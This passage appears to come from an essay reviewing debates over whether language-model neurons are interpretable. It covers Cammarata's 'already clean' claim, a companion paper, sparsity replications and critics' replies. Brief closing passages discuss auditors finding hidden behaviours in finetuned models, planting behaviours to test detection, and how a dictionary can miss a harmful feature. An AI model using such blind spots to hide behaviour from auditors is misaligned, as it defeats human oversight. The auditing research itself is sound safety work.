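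A related approach needs no text sample. It rotates a neuron's weight vector to look for directions that, when projected onto the model's vocabulary, pick out a few tokens strongly. Such projections have high kurtosis, a measure of heavy tails also used in independent component analysis. The approach assumes that the network's real parts promote small groups of tokens. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey demonstrated their own method on toy networks, where they knew the intended answer.

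### Using the neurons as the dictionary

The neurons of an MLP block are certainly parts of the computation, because the network applies its nonlinearity to each of them separately. It has been less clear whether they have meanings that anyone could write down. Many of a sparse autoencoder's latents, by contrast, have clear labels but an uncertain role in the computation.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Cammarata works at Goodfire and co-wrote some of the papers that made superposition the standard explanation for polysemantic neurons. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis. In the notation of matrix factorisation, he chooses D = I, the identity matrix, so that Z = X. Because this dictionary needs no training, it cannot vary from run to run.

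Cammarata begins with evidence from InceptionV1. Its most famous polysemantic neuron responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and he now describes it as a detector of V shapes. According to the Hindustan Times, it also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars.

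The original example of superposition was a car feature that seemed to spread into several dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata says that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons. If he is right, the example fails the third of the four tests.

He also retrained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller versions, neurons covered coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, instead of combining unrelated ones. Architectural improvements made 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, without changing the model size or data. These results challenge the older reading of InceptionV1, but an image classifier is a limited guide to language models.

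Cammarata proposes that the remaining mixtures come from what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and extends to related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A reader who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic.

He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Neurons in this kind of model multiply two values computed from their input, so their output can be positive or negative, and each sign is a pole. Counting poles amounts to using the dictionary [I, −I] with non-negative codes. A neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated one when negative therefore counts as two poles with one main job each.

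### Why 1.7% did not become 90%

Cammarata contrasts the new estimate with a project he started at OpenAI in 2023, which found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. On the blog thezvi, a long review of the essay points out that the two figures are not like for like. A third figure, from the Hindustan Times, makes the comparison more informative, because it comes from the same model as the first:

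| | 2023 project | New look at GPT-2 XL | Audit of Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |
| Units | All 307,200 neurons | 500 random neurons | Neuron poles |
| Criterion | GPT-4's explanation accounts for over half of the variance in activation | One main meaning | One main job, often with related offshoots |

On GPT-2 XL, the share of neurons counted as interpretable rose from 1.7% to 70% without any change in the network. Better tools explain some of the rise and a looser criterion explains some, but these figures don't show how much each contributed. It is much easier to agree that a neuron's strongest examples have a common theme than to predict how strongly it fires across many texts. Sampling error is minor, about four percentage points either way for 500 neurons.

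Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as a single thing. The Titanic neuron, for instance, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He included a number mainly because early readers felt lost without one.

### The companion paper

The technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), came out in November, with Cammarata as a co-author. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks, called experts. They define a neuron's role by its circuits, meaning which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, and group those circuits into modes. Most neurons have one mode, or one that matters far more than the rest. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely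 polysemantic.

In a test of sparsity, they set the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero on every forward pass, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model used them to tell passages where the neuron fires from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- Activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the most that was repairable, in the range where it fires strongly.
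- The agents wrote texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The second result matters most because it connects a written description to the network's output. The first is easier to achieve than it looks. If the judge is wrong 5% of the time, both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't, and the neuron fires in one passage out of a thousand, then only about 2% of the passages the judge flags will be ones where the neuron fires.

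Describing a neuron by its strongest activations may also miss concepts that it responds to more weakly. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2026) reports that even neurons closely tied to one concept consistently respond to others, and that different concepts produce activations in largely separate ranges. Tigges and colleagues can reply that the model depends much less on the weak activations, but the average rise in loss could be small even if the effect were large in rare cases.

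### How many neurons does one token need?

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models. For each one, they measured how many of the strongest neurons it had to keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 neurons per token. In the other three dense families the number also rose, by between 1.4 and 6 times.

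A complete account of how the largest Gemma model processes one token would therefore have to cover hundreds of thousands of active neurons. Sparse autoencoders typically use only dozens of latents at each layer, but they seldom preserve the model's output as well as the neurons do.

Tigges and colleagues' figure of 7.8% of neurons kept also excludes an expert that is active on every token. inneratom-ai found that with this expert included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons, or 12% when all the neurons are ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. The sparsity results therefore qualify the companion paper, but they do not test the claim about meanings, since a model can need many neurons that are each easy to describe. inneratom-ai also credits the research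 group Transluce with showing in 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be sparse and faithful.

### What a neuron writes

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, judge neurons by their outputs. A neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B pushes the model towards the word "John" both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in a prompt about who wrote one of the Gospels. These contexts are so different that the neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but its output has the same effect in both. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

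Facts were spread over many neurons, so making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them, but most of the neurons involved represented related concepts. The labels of individual neurons can therefore be accurate even if no single label explains the model's answer.

The fixed output vectors also mean that clean neurons would not rule out superposition in the residual stream. If W holds these vectors as columns and a holds the neuron activations, the block adds Wa to the residual stream. This is a dictionary times a code, and the dictionary is overcomplete. In GPT-2 XL, for example, each block has 6,400 neurons, but the residual stream has 1,600 dimensions. If most of those neurons have distinct meanings, the residual stream receives more concepts than it has dimensions, in directions that cannot all be orthogonal, which is superposition as defined at the start. If Cammarata's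 argument is correct, superposition is absent from the neurons but remains in the residual stream, where researchers train many of their autoencoders.

### The replies

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks its definition of a single meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. This is hard to settle, as the V-shape neuron shows, because an ingenious person can find a common theme in many mixtures. A fair test would be to write the description first and then check it on new inputs, as the companion paper does.

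His other objection is that labels for individual neurons may leave things out. The Hindustan Times reports his worry that a neuron for pointed objects could take part in a plan to seize power when it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL alone has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and labelling each neuron does not explain what the pairs do. The objection applies equally to a dictionary of latents.

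Others were harsher, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. It is unclear how anyone would measure that share, but labelling units does still fall short of explaining behaviour. The companion paper appeared after these reactions and answers part of the first complaint. The claim about 90% of poles still needs a count by people outside Goodfire, with criteria fixed beforehand, and inneratom-ai has announced one.

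### Useful without being the network's own

Barez and colleagues distinguish an ambitious kind of interpretability, which aims at a complete account of the mechanism, from a pragmatic kind, which is judged by results on tasks that matter for safety. On the pragmatic view, a dictionary can be worth having even if it's one of many that fit. Similarly, people can use PCA axes to spot outliers without believing that the axes are parts of anything.

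The best argument for this view is that dictionaries help researchers discover concepts. A dictionary can be learned without the chosen concept and labelled examples that a linear classifier needs, so it can draw attention to something in the data that nobody had thought to look for. The researcher can then collect examples, train a classifier and test interventions, and the evidence for the final claim comes from those tests. Kantamneni and colleagues compared methods on concepts that were already known, so their result is only weak evidence about how useful dictionaries are for discovery. Disagreement between training runs also matters less for discovery, because a second run supplies new candidates.

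Neurons are now a serious alternative to learned features. They need no extra training, so a learned dictionary has to improve on them to justify its own. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models.

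The pragmatic view is weakest when a safety claim depends on showing that something is absent. If no suspicious latent fires, the model may be harmless, or the dictionary may lack an atom for a harmful feature, or another latent may have absorbed that feature. One way to measure the risk of missing a harmful behaviour is to plant a known behaviour in a copy of the model and count how often auditors using the dictionary find it. This gives a detection rate for planted behaviours, which may be easier to find than those that arise in training without being planted.
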